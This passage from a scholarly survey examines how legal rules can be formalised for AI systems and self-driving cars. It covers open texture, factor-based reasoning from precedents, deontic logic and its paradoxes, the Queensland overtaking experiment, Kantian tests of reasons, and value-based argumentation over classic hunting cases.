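In *Riggs v. Palmer*, sixteen-year-old Elmer Palmer murdered his grandfather. *The Letter Of The Law* recounts that he was afraid the old man would change his will. The difficulty was that the New York statute had no explicit provision for beneficiaries who murder the person who made the will, not that any of its words were doubtful.

The lower courts let Elmer inherit, but the state's highest court reversed them in 1889, over what the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* calls a spirited dissent. Writing for the majority in *Riggs v. Palmer*, Earl found it inconceivable that legislators had meant their general inheritance laws to favour a murderer.

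The extra clause that a program needs is hard to word. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) reports a case that the clause "unless the heir murdered the testator" would miss. A man was criminally responsible for his mother-in-law's death. His wife then died too, and he stood to inherit her mother's estate through hers. The court refused to let him, even though he was inheriting from his wife and not from his victim.

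The broader clause "unless he profits from his own wrong" covers the husband, and it is just as easy to write in logic. But the program must now recognise a wrong, a profit and the right connection between them. Courts have had to work out what that connection is:

- Must the killer have intended to gain the property? In *Van Alstyne v. Tuffy*, a 1918 case, the court held that this was unnecessary.
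- Do the wrongdoer's own heirs also lose what the victim left them by will? Judge Ciparick faced this question in a later New York appeal.
- Does the principle apply outside inheritance? The court in *Ingraham v. Phillips* invoked it in 1909 in a dispute over a deed and bankruptcy law.

The clause does not help a system that cannot recognise such profit. If the system uses negation as failure, it looks for a wrongful profit, finds none and pays the murderer as before. A crude test that counted any gain following any offence would block too much, because, as Dworkin pointed out, the law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs. For example, somebody who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough can acquire a right to cross it.

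### Arguing from precedents by shared factors

Lawyers often settle doubtful classifications by comparing the case with decided ones. Kevin Ashley's program HYPO and its successor, Vincent Aleven's CATO, formalised this practice. CATO describes each case by its factors, which are patterns of fact that favour one side. *Error Analysis in LLM-based Factor Identification and Discovery* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, 2025) lists several from trade secret law. The plaintiff's case is stronger if the plaintiff took sufficient security measures or if the defendant's product is nearly identical to the plaintiff's. The defendant's case is stronger if the plaintiff disclosed the secret during negotiations or in a public forum.

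Suppose a plaintiff with sufficient security measures once won despite disclosing the secret in negotiations. In a new case, both factors are present and the defendant's product is also nearly identical. The new plaintiff can cite the precedent and argue that the present case is even stronger. In a simple model of how precedents bind, a win for one side with factors P in its favour and D against it carries over to a new case with factors P′ and D′ if

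P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D.

The winning side then has at least as much in its favour as before and nothing new against it. If the new plaintiff had also revealed the secret publicly, the second condition would fail and the defendant could distinguish the precedent.

This comparison is exact, but somebody must first decide which factors are present. Deciding whether security measures were "sufficient" is itself an act of classification, and Fungwacharakorn and colleagues found that language models also do worse on complex, context-dependent factors than on concrete ones. The method breaks one large judgement into several smaller ones, which helps a lawyer who can make them.

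Van Leeuwen and colleagues ran into similar limits when they took factors from statutes instead of cases. With a legal expert, they modelled articles of the Japanese Civil Code using ANGELIC, a method that arranges factors in a tree below a verdict. This worked well for Article 698, which says that a person who steps in to save somebody else from imminent danger is not liable for the resulting damage unless they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. But "gross negligence" is at the bottom of the tree, so the user has to enter whether it is true, false or unknown.

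Other articles were harder. Article 593 deals with free loans of property, and the group modelled it to answer whether such a loan takes effect. Their model could not directly answer a bar exam question about whether the contract has to be in writing. They drew four lessons from the exercise:

- No single model of an article answers every legal question about it.
- Articles depend on one another, and the law and its interpretation change over time.
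- How finely to divide an article's conditions is a design choice.
- One article can have several equally justified models, as the Polish example does.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied the structure of norms and chose not to address whether particular facts meet a condition. The obstacles they found therefore add to the problem of open texture. They also stress that many articles are straightforward, so their results are no reason to give up on formalising statutes.

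For vehicles, Prakken doubts that reasoning from factors will help much. Ashley designed HYPO for an advocate who needs arguments for both sides at short notice, whereas a car needs one dependable conclusion about how to drive. Dutch case law on traffic accidents rarely provides one. The owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless the accident was due to *force majeure*, and what counts as *force majeure* depends heavily on the details of the case. One court, for example, remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. Statistical learning from these decisions would require a stable set of known factors, many cases and little inconsistency, and Prakken thinks the case law meets none of these conditions.

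He still thinks precedents are useful during design, for example as a source of test scenarios. Designers can also turn precedents into rules, as Borges and colleagues did for the solid line on German roads. They examined 173 court decisions and found 35 that laid down a norm. Under one of these norms, a driver may cross the line to pass a parked vehicle if this does not endanger other traffic, but a car applying it must still judge what counts as danger.

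*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on using formally verified law to train legal AI, suggests a more modest role for logic. Even where a legal standard is open-textured, a program could check that an argument addresses every required factor in the right order, with valid steps between them. This check would improve a legal opinion, but a self-driving car could pass it and still misjudge every factor.

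### Creating new classification rules by analogy

Adrian, Kohlhase and Rapp (2021), in *A Novel Understanding of Legal Syllogism as a Starting Point*, argue that no list of classification rules can be complete, because the facts of cases vary endlessly. Defeasible logic can withdraw a conclusion, but it cannot add a rule its programmers left out. Judges routinely add such rules. Adrian and colleagues call this reasoning "ampliative", meaning that its conclusions go beyond what the premises contain, and they think it works by analogy.

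The similarity circle is a device borrowed from the German legal theorist Ulrich Klug. For example, every doglike animal is a mammal, cats are doglike, and so cats are mammals. Once somebody has defined "doglike", the conclusion follows by ordinary deduction. The definition is the hard part, because one based on fur and four legs would leave out whales.

Kohlhase, Adrian and Rapp (2021), in *Context Graphs for Ampliative Analogical Legal Reasoning and Argumentation*, outline how a machine might find such analogies. A context graph is a network of small, internally consistent theories. One theory might contain the facts of a case, and another the conditions of a norm. The proposed system would work as follows:

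1. It searches for a "view", a mapping from the norm's conditions to the facts.
2. A theorem prover checks that each condition, translated by the mapping, follows from the facts.
3. If the check succeeds, the system adds the norm's consequences to the case, translated in the same way.
4. It looks for arguments against the mapping and resolves any conflict.

The example is a German exercise for first-year law students. Sixteen-year-old Fabian spends 50 euros of saved pocket money on a realistic toy pistol, although his parents have forbidden him to buy such things. His parents want the money back, but the seller, who has kept the banknotes separately, refuses. A provision of the German Civil Code lets owners reclaim their property, so the system would map "owner" to Fabian. The counterargument is that he transferred the notes to the seller. But a minor's agreement can be invalid if the parents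 object, and here their objection prevails, so Fabian still owns the notes and can reclaim them.

The example shows how the system would keep track of competing arguments, but it is a weak test of the system's ability to create rules. Nearly every step relies on provisions already in the legal code, and classifying Fabian as the owner of his pocket money is an obvious step. Kohlhase and colleagues present only a plan for the system. Their existing software could find a mapping only if no theorem proving was needed, and they expected to need much stronger search methods, possibly including machine learning.

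They do promise that any classification the system certifies will be syntactically correct, meaning that the mapping is well formed, but a court might still reject it. They also concede that the search may be undecidable, so no procedure is guaranteed to settle every case. A legal researcher could discard a bad analogy or wait for a better one, but a car would be making new legal rules for itself in traffic and might revise them badly.

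### Replacing the term with a measurable stand-in

Prakken finds it more promising to avoid the full legal meaning of a term. A manufacturer only needs a policy that keeps its cars within the law, which it could agree on with the government. Insurers' internal guidelines for settling claims with each other might also help.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes two ways to find such stand-ins. The first is to use court rulings and established formulas. For example, German law requires a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, and a common rule of thumb puts this at half the speedometer reading in metres. The second is to measure how people drive. For example, researchers analysed hundreds of lane changes to determine how much sideways movement typically amounts to interference.

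Numerical stand-ins for a legal term are easy to compute, but they can disagree. At 100 km/h, the common guideline of half the speedometer reading gives a following distance of 50 metres, while the equally familiar two-second gap gives about 56 metres. A car 53 metres behind a lorry complies with the first and violates the second. Ice and worn tyres affect how much distance is sufficient, but they change neither figure.

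Figures taken from human driving can also set a lower standard than the law requires. The survey compares them to the way courts judge reasonableness, by what is socially normal. But Prakken reports that when two motor vehicles collide in the Netherlands, only a perfect driver can fully escape liability, which a car that copies typical drivers would not be.

Westhofen and colleagues found a way to preserve some of the doubt that a single threshold hides. The German distance rule applies "generally", and nobody can list all the exceptions. So they wrote one test for situations that certainly satisfy the rule and another for certain violations. In simplified form, their partial definitions give these results for a car that is too close to the one ahead:

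- If it is travelling in a convoy, the rule may not apply, and the tests report no violation.
- If it is outside a convoy and moving faster than 10 metres per second, it violates the rule.
- If it is outside a convoy and moving more slowly, neither test gives an answer, because it may just be setting off in a queue.

An agent could treat every undecided case as forbidden, but too much caution can also break the law, as with the Google car that held up traffic. Any measurable substitute for "causing danger" therefore has to allow for the duty not to impede traffic. Prakken expects such general clauses to be harder to replace than terms like "a short distance". The Dutch ban on causing danger is also partly meant to catch dangerous behaviour that the specific rules miss, and a fixed list of measurements would miss some of it too.

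Legislators can make stand-ins easier to use by accepting a degree of error. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) quotes the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, under which a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A regulator can set a target for this risk and test cars against it, but officials still have to decide what level is acceptable. The review found German law less helpful because its wording is so ambiguous or contradictory that developers may have to wait for court cases to settle what it means.

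Manufacturers and regulators who agree on a numerical stand-in for a legal term therefore make the judgement in advance for a whole class of situations. A car can apply the resulting rule in milliseconds and others can check it, but the rule cannot respond to whatever is unusual about a particular case. Unless the legislature gives the figure legal force, a court can still find that a car that kept exactly 50 metres behind a lorry on black ice was too close.

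## Duties and prohibitions in deontic logic

In the rules discussed so far, the O in ORx is only a label on the conclusion. A program can use these rules to derive that a driver must give way, but not what follows from that duty, such as that the driver may not drive on. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, supplies the rules for drawing such conclusions. Philosophers have developed it since the 1950s, at first by adapting the logic of necessity and possibility.

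### Standard deontic logic

Let Op mean "it is obligatory that p". Two definitions then cover prohibition and permission:

- Fp = O¬p: p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.
- Pp = ¬O¬p: p is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory.

Logicians usually explain O with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Some of these worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in our world happens in them. Op is true if p holds in every acceptable world, Pp if it holds in at least one, and Fp if it holds in none. Our own world need not be acceptable, so a driver can have a duty to give way and fail to give way.

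The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives them as follows, under slightly different names:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "q whenever p" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its opposite is not, so duties never conflict.
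- **Necessitation:** if p is a truth of logic, then so is Op.

Axiom D corresponds to the assumption that at least one world is acceptable. If Op and O¬p were both true, p would have to be both true and false in that world.

This logic has some awkward consequences for law. It defines "permissible" as "not forbidden", so it cannot distinguish an express permission, such as the Dutch permission to leave the rightmost lane in a traffic jam, from a legislature's silence on the matter. It also makes whatever an obligatory act logically implies obligatory, a principle known as inheritance. The philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that a duty to post a letter therefore implies a duty to post it or burn it. A car with a duty to brake for a red light would likewise have a duty to brake or accelerate. This does no harm while the program keeps the original duty, but a motion planner that received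 only the derived one could satisfy it by accelerating.

### A collision on the motorway

The most influential objection to standard deontic logic comes from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only when somebody has violated another duty. Suppose that cars may not stop on a motorway in normal traffic, but a car that has hit another must stop. Let c mean that the car collides and s that it stops:

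1. O¬c: the car ought not to collide.
2. O(¬c → ¬s): it ought to be that if the car does not collide, it does not stop.
3. c → Os: if the car collides, it ought to stop.
4. c: the car collides.

These four statements are compatible, and none of them follows from the others. Yet standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them:

5. O¬c → O¬s (from 2, by K)
6. O¬s (from 1 and 5)
7. Os (from 3 and 4)
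8. ¬O¬s (from 7, by D)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. The O stands outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3, but translating both lines the same way does not help. If line 2 becomes ¬c → O¬s, it follows from line 4 alone, since a conditional with a false condition is automatically true. If line 3 becomes O(c → s), it follows from line 1 alone. But O(c → ¬s) follows from line 1 in the same way, so the logic would give equal support to a duty to drive off after a collision.

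Giving up axiom D removes the contradiction but leaves the car with both a duty to stop and a duty not to stop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a broken promise to show another oddity. The logic combines separate duties into one, so a person who has broken a promise ought to keep it *and* apologise for not keeping it. Similarly, the car ought to avoid the collision *and* stop as though it had failed to avoid it.

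Contrary-to-duty obligations apply when an agent has broken a rule. Real cars need them because they will sometimes brake too late or end up in the wrong lane, and the law imposes many requirements on what they must do next.

### Conflicts between duties

Duties can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, uses the example of one traffic law that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another that forbids stopping in front of military bases. A local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Axiom D implies that this cannot happen. Without D, the logic permits the conflict but derives every other duty from it:

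1. Op: the car must stop.
2. O¬p: the car must not stop.
3. O(p ∧ ¬p) (from 1 and 2, by combining duties)
4. (p ∧ ¬p) → q (a contradiction implies anything)
5. O(p ∧ ¬p) → Oq (from 4, by inheritance)
6. Oq (from 3 and 5)

Here q can be anything at all, such as reversing into the traffic behind.

Logicians have tried to block this derivation at various points. Some allow two duties to combine only if it is possible to fulfil both, which stops the derivation at line 3. Others let a duty pass to its consequences only if the original act is permissible. A third group changes the underlying logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything, but most such systems then lose some good arguments. In many of them, for example, "Smith must do alternative service" does not follow from "Smith must fight or do alternative service" and "Smith must not fight".

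All these restrictions stop the program from drawing absurd conclusions, but the car at the stop sign still has two duties and cannot fulfil both.

### Three repairs and what they cost

The oldest of the main repairs treats conditional duties as a separate kind of statement. O(s | c), read "if c, then s is obligatory", is true if s holds in the best of the worlds where c holds. The motorway example then needs only a ranking of outcomes, from best to worst:

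1. no collision, and the car keeps moving
2. no collision, but the car stops
3. a collision, and the car stops
4. a collision, and the car drives off

The best outcome overall has no collision, so the car ought not to collide. The best outcome with a collision has the car stopping, so O(s | c), the obligation to stop given a collision, is also true, and the two obligations are consistent. However, even when the car has collided, O(s | c) does not imply Os, the unconditional obligation needed to instruct the car to stop, because in the best worlds overall there was no collision and the car is still moving.

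It would be a mistake to always infer Os from c and O(s | c). James Forrester's 1984 example is the rule that if Doe kills his mother, he must kill her gently. If the fact that Doe will kill her were enough for the inference, he would now have a duty to kill her gently, although he could still refrain from killing her. A planning program could make the same mistake if it predicted that it would overtake illegally and derived a duty to overtake illegally but with care.

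Defenders of the ranking approach therefore often allow the step only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. The program has to distinguish settled conditions, such as a past collision, from the agent's own next act, which is still open.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats a norm as a pair of a condition and a duty, not as a statement that is true or false. The program takes the facts as input and outputs the duties whose conditions are met. For the motorway, the pairs are (always, don't collide), (no collision, don't stop) and (collision, stop). Given a collision, the first and third pairs apply, so the output is "don't collide" and "stop".

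This comes closer to how a rule-based program works, but the designer must choose whether outputs may serve as inputs. If they may, "don't collide" triggers the second pair and the conflict returns, unless the designer adds a constraint to prevent it. If they may not, the car cannot chain duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, because duties are outputs and not sentences, it is unclear how to combine them with statements about knowledge, belief or agency. This is a problem for a car that needs to reason that the driver opposite believes she has to stop.

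Defeasible deontic logic adds the operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to a logic of ranked rules with exceptions. It also has an operator for compensation, usually written ⊗. "Don't damage another car ⊗ pay for the repair" means that the first duty applies and that, if somebody violates it, the second applies as compensation. In the motorway example, the duty to stop after a collision can outrank the general ban on stopping. This reasoning is also fast, since computing time in the basic logic grows only in proportion to the number and length of the rules.

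However, somebody has to write every ranking and every compensating duty. If two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, the logic draws neither conclusion, so it does not determine what the car at the military base should do. The compensation operator also risks letting the agent treat a speeding fine as the price of speeding, as a penalty in an optimiser's score does.

None of these repairs is generally accepted, but designers can compare them before building anything, for example in LogiKEy, a framework for running different deontic logics on the same set of norms.

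### The Queensland overtaking rules

Most of this literature tests its logics on puzzles of three or four sentences. *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) instead uses real traffic rules and compares the results with the judgements of human drivers. It uses defeasible deontic logic because the rules have many exceptions.

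Rule 140, for example, says that a driver must not overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. A second paper on the same experiment, by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, prints the encoding:

- r140: ⇒ F(overtake)
- r140exc: clear view, and can safely overtake ⇒ P(overtake)
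- r140exc outranks r140

Overtaking is thus forbidden unless the car's data establish both conditions.

The facts came from a driving simulator that recorded the position, speed and surroundings of each vehicle every 0.05 seconds. The researchers wrote 694 database queries by hand to decide whether each condition in the rules was true at a given moment. Some queries needed only a lane number, but those for vague conditions such as "can safely overtake" calculated a threshold using formulas from traffic research. A reasoning program then applied the encoded rules and returned a permission or a prohibition. One manoeuvre lasted 11.1 seconds and required 222 verdicts. Of the moments shown, the car broke the rules only at 5.9 seconds, when it failed to take account of an approaching vehicle, but this made the whole manoeuvre illegal.

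For the test, the team designed eight overtaking scenarios with five versions of each. Two versions were clearly legal or illegal, and three were close to a threshold. For instance, if the system calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, a gap of 1 or 20 metres was a clear case and a gap of 9 or 11 metres was borderline. Thirty-two licensed drivers, including eight driving instructors who served as experts, watched videos of the manoeuvres. They judged whether each was legal and, if not, gave the reason. Ten people judged each manoeuvre, which produced 400 judgements.

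| Type of manoeuvre | Agreement on legality | Agreement on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 86% |
| Borderline | 59% | 59% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues expected people to agree with the system in close to 100% of clear cases and 50% of borderline ones, and they call the method promising. The results for clear cases partly support that view. People disagreed with the system in 27 of 160 judgements, and some of those disagreements were human errors. Several participants, including instructors, objected to a manoeuvre because the car overtook on the left, which can be lawful in Queensland. The 59% agreement on borderline cases is much less informative, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. It shows that the cases were hard, but not that the system's thresholds were correct.

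The judges' answers are also a weak standard. They were impressions of the law based on a video, no court or lawyer checked them, and the published results do not separate the instructors from the other drivers.

The experiment tests only part of the logic. Rule 140 is a prohibition with an exception, which ordinary ranked rules can handle. The participants judged only whether a manoeuvre was legal, not what the car had to do after breaking a rule, so the results don't show how well the logic handles compensating duties. The results also depended heavily on the hand-written queries, in which the team decided what "safely" meant. The system did not run in real time.

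### What the obligation operator leaves out

Even a perfect deontic logic would only work out what follows from duties that somebody has already stated, whatever their basis. The ranking approach also makes duties look rather like a by-product of good outcomes. The philosopher John Horty showed how this approach can go wrong. In his example, a person with five dollars can keep them or gamble them, and gambling either wins five more or loses everything. The person gambles in all the best possible worlds, because those are the worlds where the gamble pays off. The logic therefore implies that the person ought to gamble, although nobody would advise this without knowing the odds.

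A car stuck behind a tractor before a blind bend is in a similar position. In the best worlds, it overtakes and nothing is coming. But the car controls whether it pulls out, not whether the road is clear, so what ought to be the case is a poor guide to what the car ought to do.

Logicians have responded by adding an operator for "the agent sees to it that". If b means that the junction is blocked, the operator separates two duties that plain O¬b does not distinguish. One is a duty not to block the junction oneself. The other is a duty to see to it that the junction stays clear, which would also require the car to stop other vehicles from blocking it. Traffic law normally imposes only the first.

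*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) applies such an operator to RSS, a set of safety rules for self-driving cars. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. If this is written as a duty to see to it that no such collision happens, the duty remains in force even when a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of the car, and no engineer can design a controller that fulfils it. The paper therefore rewrites the rule as a duty not to deliberately ensure a collision. In the technical sense used here, the car ensures a collision deliberately only if it could still have acted in a way that didn't guarantee one, so it can't violate the duty once the collision is unavoidable.

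This solves the problem of the blameless car, but it also excuses some cars that are to blame. A car that drives a metre behind a lorry does not ensure a collision, because the lorry may never brake. When the lorry does brake, the collision is already unavoidable. The car has complied with the rewritten rule throughout, so a separate duty to keep a safe distance is needed.

### Testing the reasons for an act

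Some philosophers have tried to formalise deontological reasoning more directly, starting from Immanuel Kant. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, begin with the idea that people always act for reasons. They represent an act as an "action plan" of the form C ⇒ A, which means that the agent takes the conditions C as sufficient reason to do A. If the reasons justify the act for one agent, consistency requires that they justify it for anyone else in the same position. An action plan passes their generalisation test only if agent a can rationally believe that the following is possible:

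C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x))

In words, the agent's reasons still apply and the agent acts on them, even though everyone with the same reasons does the same. Suppose a shopper steals a watch because she wants a new one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would put its watches under glass and hire guards. She could then no longer get away with it, so her plan fails the test.

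A second test protects autonomy by checking whether one plan interferes with another. For example, a pedestrian plans to cross the street to catch a bus if no cars are coming. Pulling her back when the street is empty interferes with this plan. The same movement does not interfere when it pulls her out of the path of a car she has not noticed, because her plan never included crossing in front of a car.

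The agent considers consequences only at the third stage, where it must choose a plan that it can rationally believe does at least as much good as any other plan that passes the first two tests. Sileno and Zurek's optimiser has the same structure. It maximises a value within the region the norms allow.

Hooker and Kim designed the scheme as an alternative to an earlier system that gave each duty a score. In such a system, a company might frame an innocent manager for fraud to please 10,000 shareholders, unless the penalty for violating her autonomy grew with the number of people who gained. They see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people gain.

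Unlike the operator O, their tests reject an act because of a defect in its reasons. They still rely on forecasts, because whether the theft generalises depends on how shops would respond to mass theft, which is a question of fact. The tests also do not produce legal duties. A pedestrian has to wait at a red light even with no traffic in sight, but crossing would pass the generalisation test, because it would still get people to the other side if everyone did it.

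### Making conflicts in the law explicit

Wright takes up a different idea of Kant's, that people who disagree about their rights need a public authority to settle the matter. In a legitimate legal system, that authority's decisions generally take priority over anyone's private moral judgement. Kant also held that duties cannot conflict. Legal duties do conflict in practice, as the stop sign at the military base shows, but Wright reads Kant's claim as a requirement that a state not enforce contradictory duties. Whoever finds a conflict therefore has to resolve it by qualifying one of the rules.

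For that reason Wright objects to logics that merely contain the damage from a conflict. The proposed program brings the conflict into the open. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that looks for every set of conclusions that is consistent and fully supported by the rules. Each legal rule carries an open-ended exception, and the program records which exceptions it had to use. Applied to the stop sign, the method yields three sets:

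- The car must stop, and the ban on stopping at bases has an exception here.
- The car must not stop, and the duty to stop at signs has an exception here.
- Both rules have an exception, and there is no decision either way.

Wright adds a requirement that every acceptable set contain a ruling, which eliminates the third. Somebody must then choose between the other two.

The paper's main example is a shooting in self-defence. The act meets the definitions of both murder and self-defence, so the program returns one set in which the shooting is forbidden and one in which it is permissible. Criminal law long ago settled this conflict in favour of self-defence. The programmer therefore writes that exception into the murder rule, and the program then returns a single answer. The open-ended exception remains for defences that nobody has yet considered.

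The program doesn't give grounds for the choice, so it is more useful at the design stage than on the road. Engineers could run it on many simulated situations and take the conflicts it finds to a regulator. In the Netherlands, it could have exposed the clash over Article 54 before the Supreme Court resolved it. But the search grows quickly, because every rule that may have an exception doubles the number of combinations. Twenty such rules give more than a million combinations before the program discards the inconsistent ones.

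Wright also makes the duty to obey a law depend on its legitimacy. On this view, a law that violates fundamental rights binds nobody. The program doesn't check legitimacy, so a person has to do that before entering the rules.

### How to describe the act

Both Kantian proposals need information that a list of duties does not contain. Hooker and Kim's proposal needs the agent's reasons. Wright's murder rule depends on whether the shooter acted intentionally and caused the death, and the self-defence rule depends on whether the shooter was under attack and had tried to retreat. Wright enters this information by hand and leaves other parts of the machine to supply it. Even whether a car caused a death can be hard to determine, for instance if another vehicle pushed it into a cyclist.

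An old objection to Kantian ethics is that its verdict on an act depends on how the act is described. Hooker and Kim illustrate this with an ambulance driver who has no patient on board but uses the siren to get to a meeting. Suppose his reasons are that he is late for an appointment with his boss, traffic is heavy and he can get away with it. Those circumstances are rare, so if every ambulance driver used the siren in them, hardly anyone would notice, and the plan passes the universalisation test. Now suppose his reasons are that it is important to be on time, he will be late without the siren and he can get away with it. If every driver acted on those reasons, the city would start checking, and the plan fails.

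They reply that the driver cannot pick whichever description he likes. An action plan must be "maximal", meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's actual reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, the boss and the traffic are not his real reasons, and the test applies to the broader plan.

Requiring plans to be maximal deals with a driver who disguises his reasons, but not with one who really would use the siren only for his boss. The second driver's plan is already maximal, and it passes the generalisation test because his circumstances are so rare. It would have to fail one of the other tests, perhaps because the siren forces other drivers off the road. Hooker and Kim also concede that, for now, people must identify the maximal plans.

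Engineers can read the conditions in a machine's code, but Hooker and Kim treat the programmer, not the machine, as the moral agent. If a programmer writes "use the siren when late for the boss", the machine certainly acts on that narrow condition, but we still have to ask why the programmer chose it. A learned driving policy may have no written conditions at all. Engineers could vary the situation and record when the siren comes on, but this would reveal a pattern of behaviour, not necessarily a reason.

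The objection has a better answer in law than in ethics, because the law usually fixes the relevant description of an act. Wright's murder rule lists the elements of the offence, and the shooter cannot escape it by calling the act something else. If a statute allows sirens only in an emergency, it does not matter whether the driver considers his meeting one. The machine must still recognise an emergency, and the statute may not settle whether fetching blood for tomorrow's operation qualifies.

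## Purposes and values as reasons for reading a rule

A lawyer deciding whether fetching blood for tomorrow's operation is an emergency would probably ask why the law lets ambulances use sirens. If the reason is to reach people who would otherwise die waiting, the trip does not qualify, since the blood will arrive in time at normal speed. This is teleological reasoning, and researchers in AI and law have tried since the early 1990s to state it precisely enough for a machine to apply.

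### Three uses of a purpose

When a rule's words allow more than one reading, its purpose can help to choose between them. In the example of the scooter in the park, "vehicle" may or may not include scooters, and the purpose of the ban can decide which reading to adopt.

Sometimes a rule's words clearly cover a case that its purpose does not. In *Rules are Made to be Broken*, the computer scientists Bench-Capon and Modgil imagine that somebody has a heart attack in the middle of a park closed to vehicles. An ambulance is a vehicle on any reading, but the ban exists to keep people in the park safe, and enforcing it here would leave one of them to die. A court that declines to apply the ban narrows the rule to the cases its purpose covers, which is called teleological reduction.

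A rule's words can also miss a case that its purpose covers. A horse is not a vehicle, but someone galloping one along the footpaths endangers walkers as much as a motorcyclist would. Applying the ban to the rider would be a teleological extension. Many legal systems forbid courts to extend criminal prohibitions in this way against an accused person.

These uses carry different risks for an autonomous agent. A small delivery robot that wrongly extends the ban to itself only loses time, but it breaks the law if it wrongly narrows the ban or extends an exemption meant for ambulances to itself.

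None of this is the same as choosing whatever has the best results. Suppose the robot could deliver hot meals sooner by crossing the park. An optimiser would count the hot meals in favour of crossing, but nobody adopted the ban to speed up deliveries. An argument from purpose needs a premise that attributes the purpose to a legal source:

1. The ban on vehicles serves the safety of people in the park.
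2. Keeping this ambulance out would endanger a person in the park.
3. So the ban does not apply to this ambulance.

Line 1 is a claim about the law, and a lawyer would support it from the text, the drafting history or earlier judgments. Bench-Capon and Sartor say in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* that lawyers can also trace a dispute back to competing values and appeal to the priorities already shown in the community's case law. In their view, anyone who rejects those priorities is no longer making a legal argument but a political one. The step to line 3 is also defeasible, because the ban may have a second purpose that the ambulance would frustrate.

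### Three hunting cases

Much of the research on purposes goes back to three cases that American law students read:

- ***Pierson v. Post* (1805):** Post was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post sued and lost, because he had never had possession of the fox.
- ***Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1704):** Keeble made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond, shooting them and selling them. Hickeringill fired guns out of malice to scare the ducks away. Keeble won.
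- ***Young v. Hitchens* (1844):** Young, a commercial fisherman, was closing a net about half a mile long. When the gap was only a few dozen feet wide, a rival, Hitchens, went in and caught the fish. Young lost.

Don Berman and Carole Hafner argued in 1993 that the facts these cases share cannot explain why Young lost. Bench-Capon's *The Missing Link Revisited* retells their argument using factors. One factor favours Young, who was earning his living. Three favour Hitchens: Young had not yet caught the fish, the water was open to everyone, and the two men were competitors.

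Neither precedent applies directly to the new case. Young's claim is weaker than Keeble's because Keeble owned his pond. Hitchens's defence is weaker than the defence against Post, because Post was hunting for pleasure and Young was working. Bench-Capon also rewrote each case as two opposing rules with a priority between them. The earlier decisions were consistent with either priority in *Young*, so a program that checks only for consistency cannot determine which priority to apply.

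But the judges had given reasons. In *Pierson* they wanted certainty, since a right based on merely seeing or chasing an animal would be "a fertile source of quarrels". In *Keeble* they wanted to encourage people who supply the nation's markets. In *Young* the same fish would reach the market whoever landed them, so productivity was no reason to prefer either man, and the judges could decide the case on the need for certainty.

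### Letting values decide between arguments

Bench-Capon turned this idea into value-based argumentation. A framework of this kind contains a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which, and a value that each argument promotes. It also contains a ranking of the values, known as an audience because different audiences find different arguments persuasive. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if

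A attacks B, and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

In *Keeble*, one argument is that Keeble should win because he was earning a living, which promotes productivity. The other is that Hickeringill should win because Keeble had not caught the ducks, which promotes certainty. The two arguments attack each other, and only the attack from the argument with the higher-ranked value succeeds. The ranking therefore decides between them without showing that either contains a mistake.

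*Young* is harder because both men can appeal to productivity. If productivity ranks above certainty, Young's argument from his livelihood defeats the argument that Young had not caught the fish. But Hitchens was earning a living too, so the two arguments from livelihood defeat each other, and the framework allows either man to win. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that a framework is sure to have a single answer only if it has no cycle of attacks among arguments that all promote the same value.

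Bench-Capon and Sartor avoid this deadlock by comparing sets of values. They start from a list of triples (f, o, v), each meaning that factor f favours outcome o because that outcome promotes value v. A rule combines factors that favour the same outcome and promotes all their values. Young's rule promotes only productivity. Hitchens's rule rests on his own livelihood and Young's lack of possession, so it promotes productivity and certainty. Hitchens's rule therefore promotes every value that Young's does and one more, so Hitchens wins if promoting an extra value is never a disadvantage.

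They call the result a theory, and a lawyer builds it from the precedents. In each decision, one rule prevailed over another, which suggests that the values behind the winning rule rank higher. The lawyer can then apply that ranking to a new case. In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon describe a program that helps people build such theories and turns them into executable code.

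The following table applies two rankings to the hunting cases. It omits Keeble's ownership of the pond because, on Bench-Capon's reading, the judgment did not rely on it.

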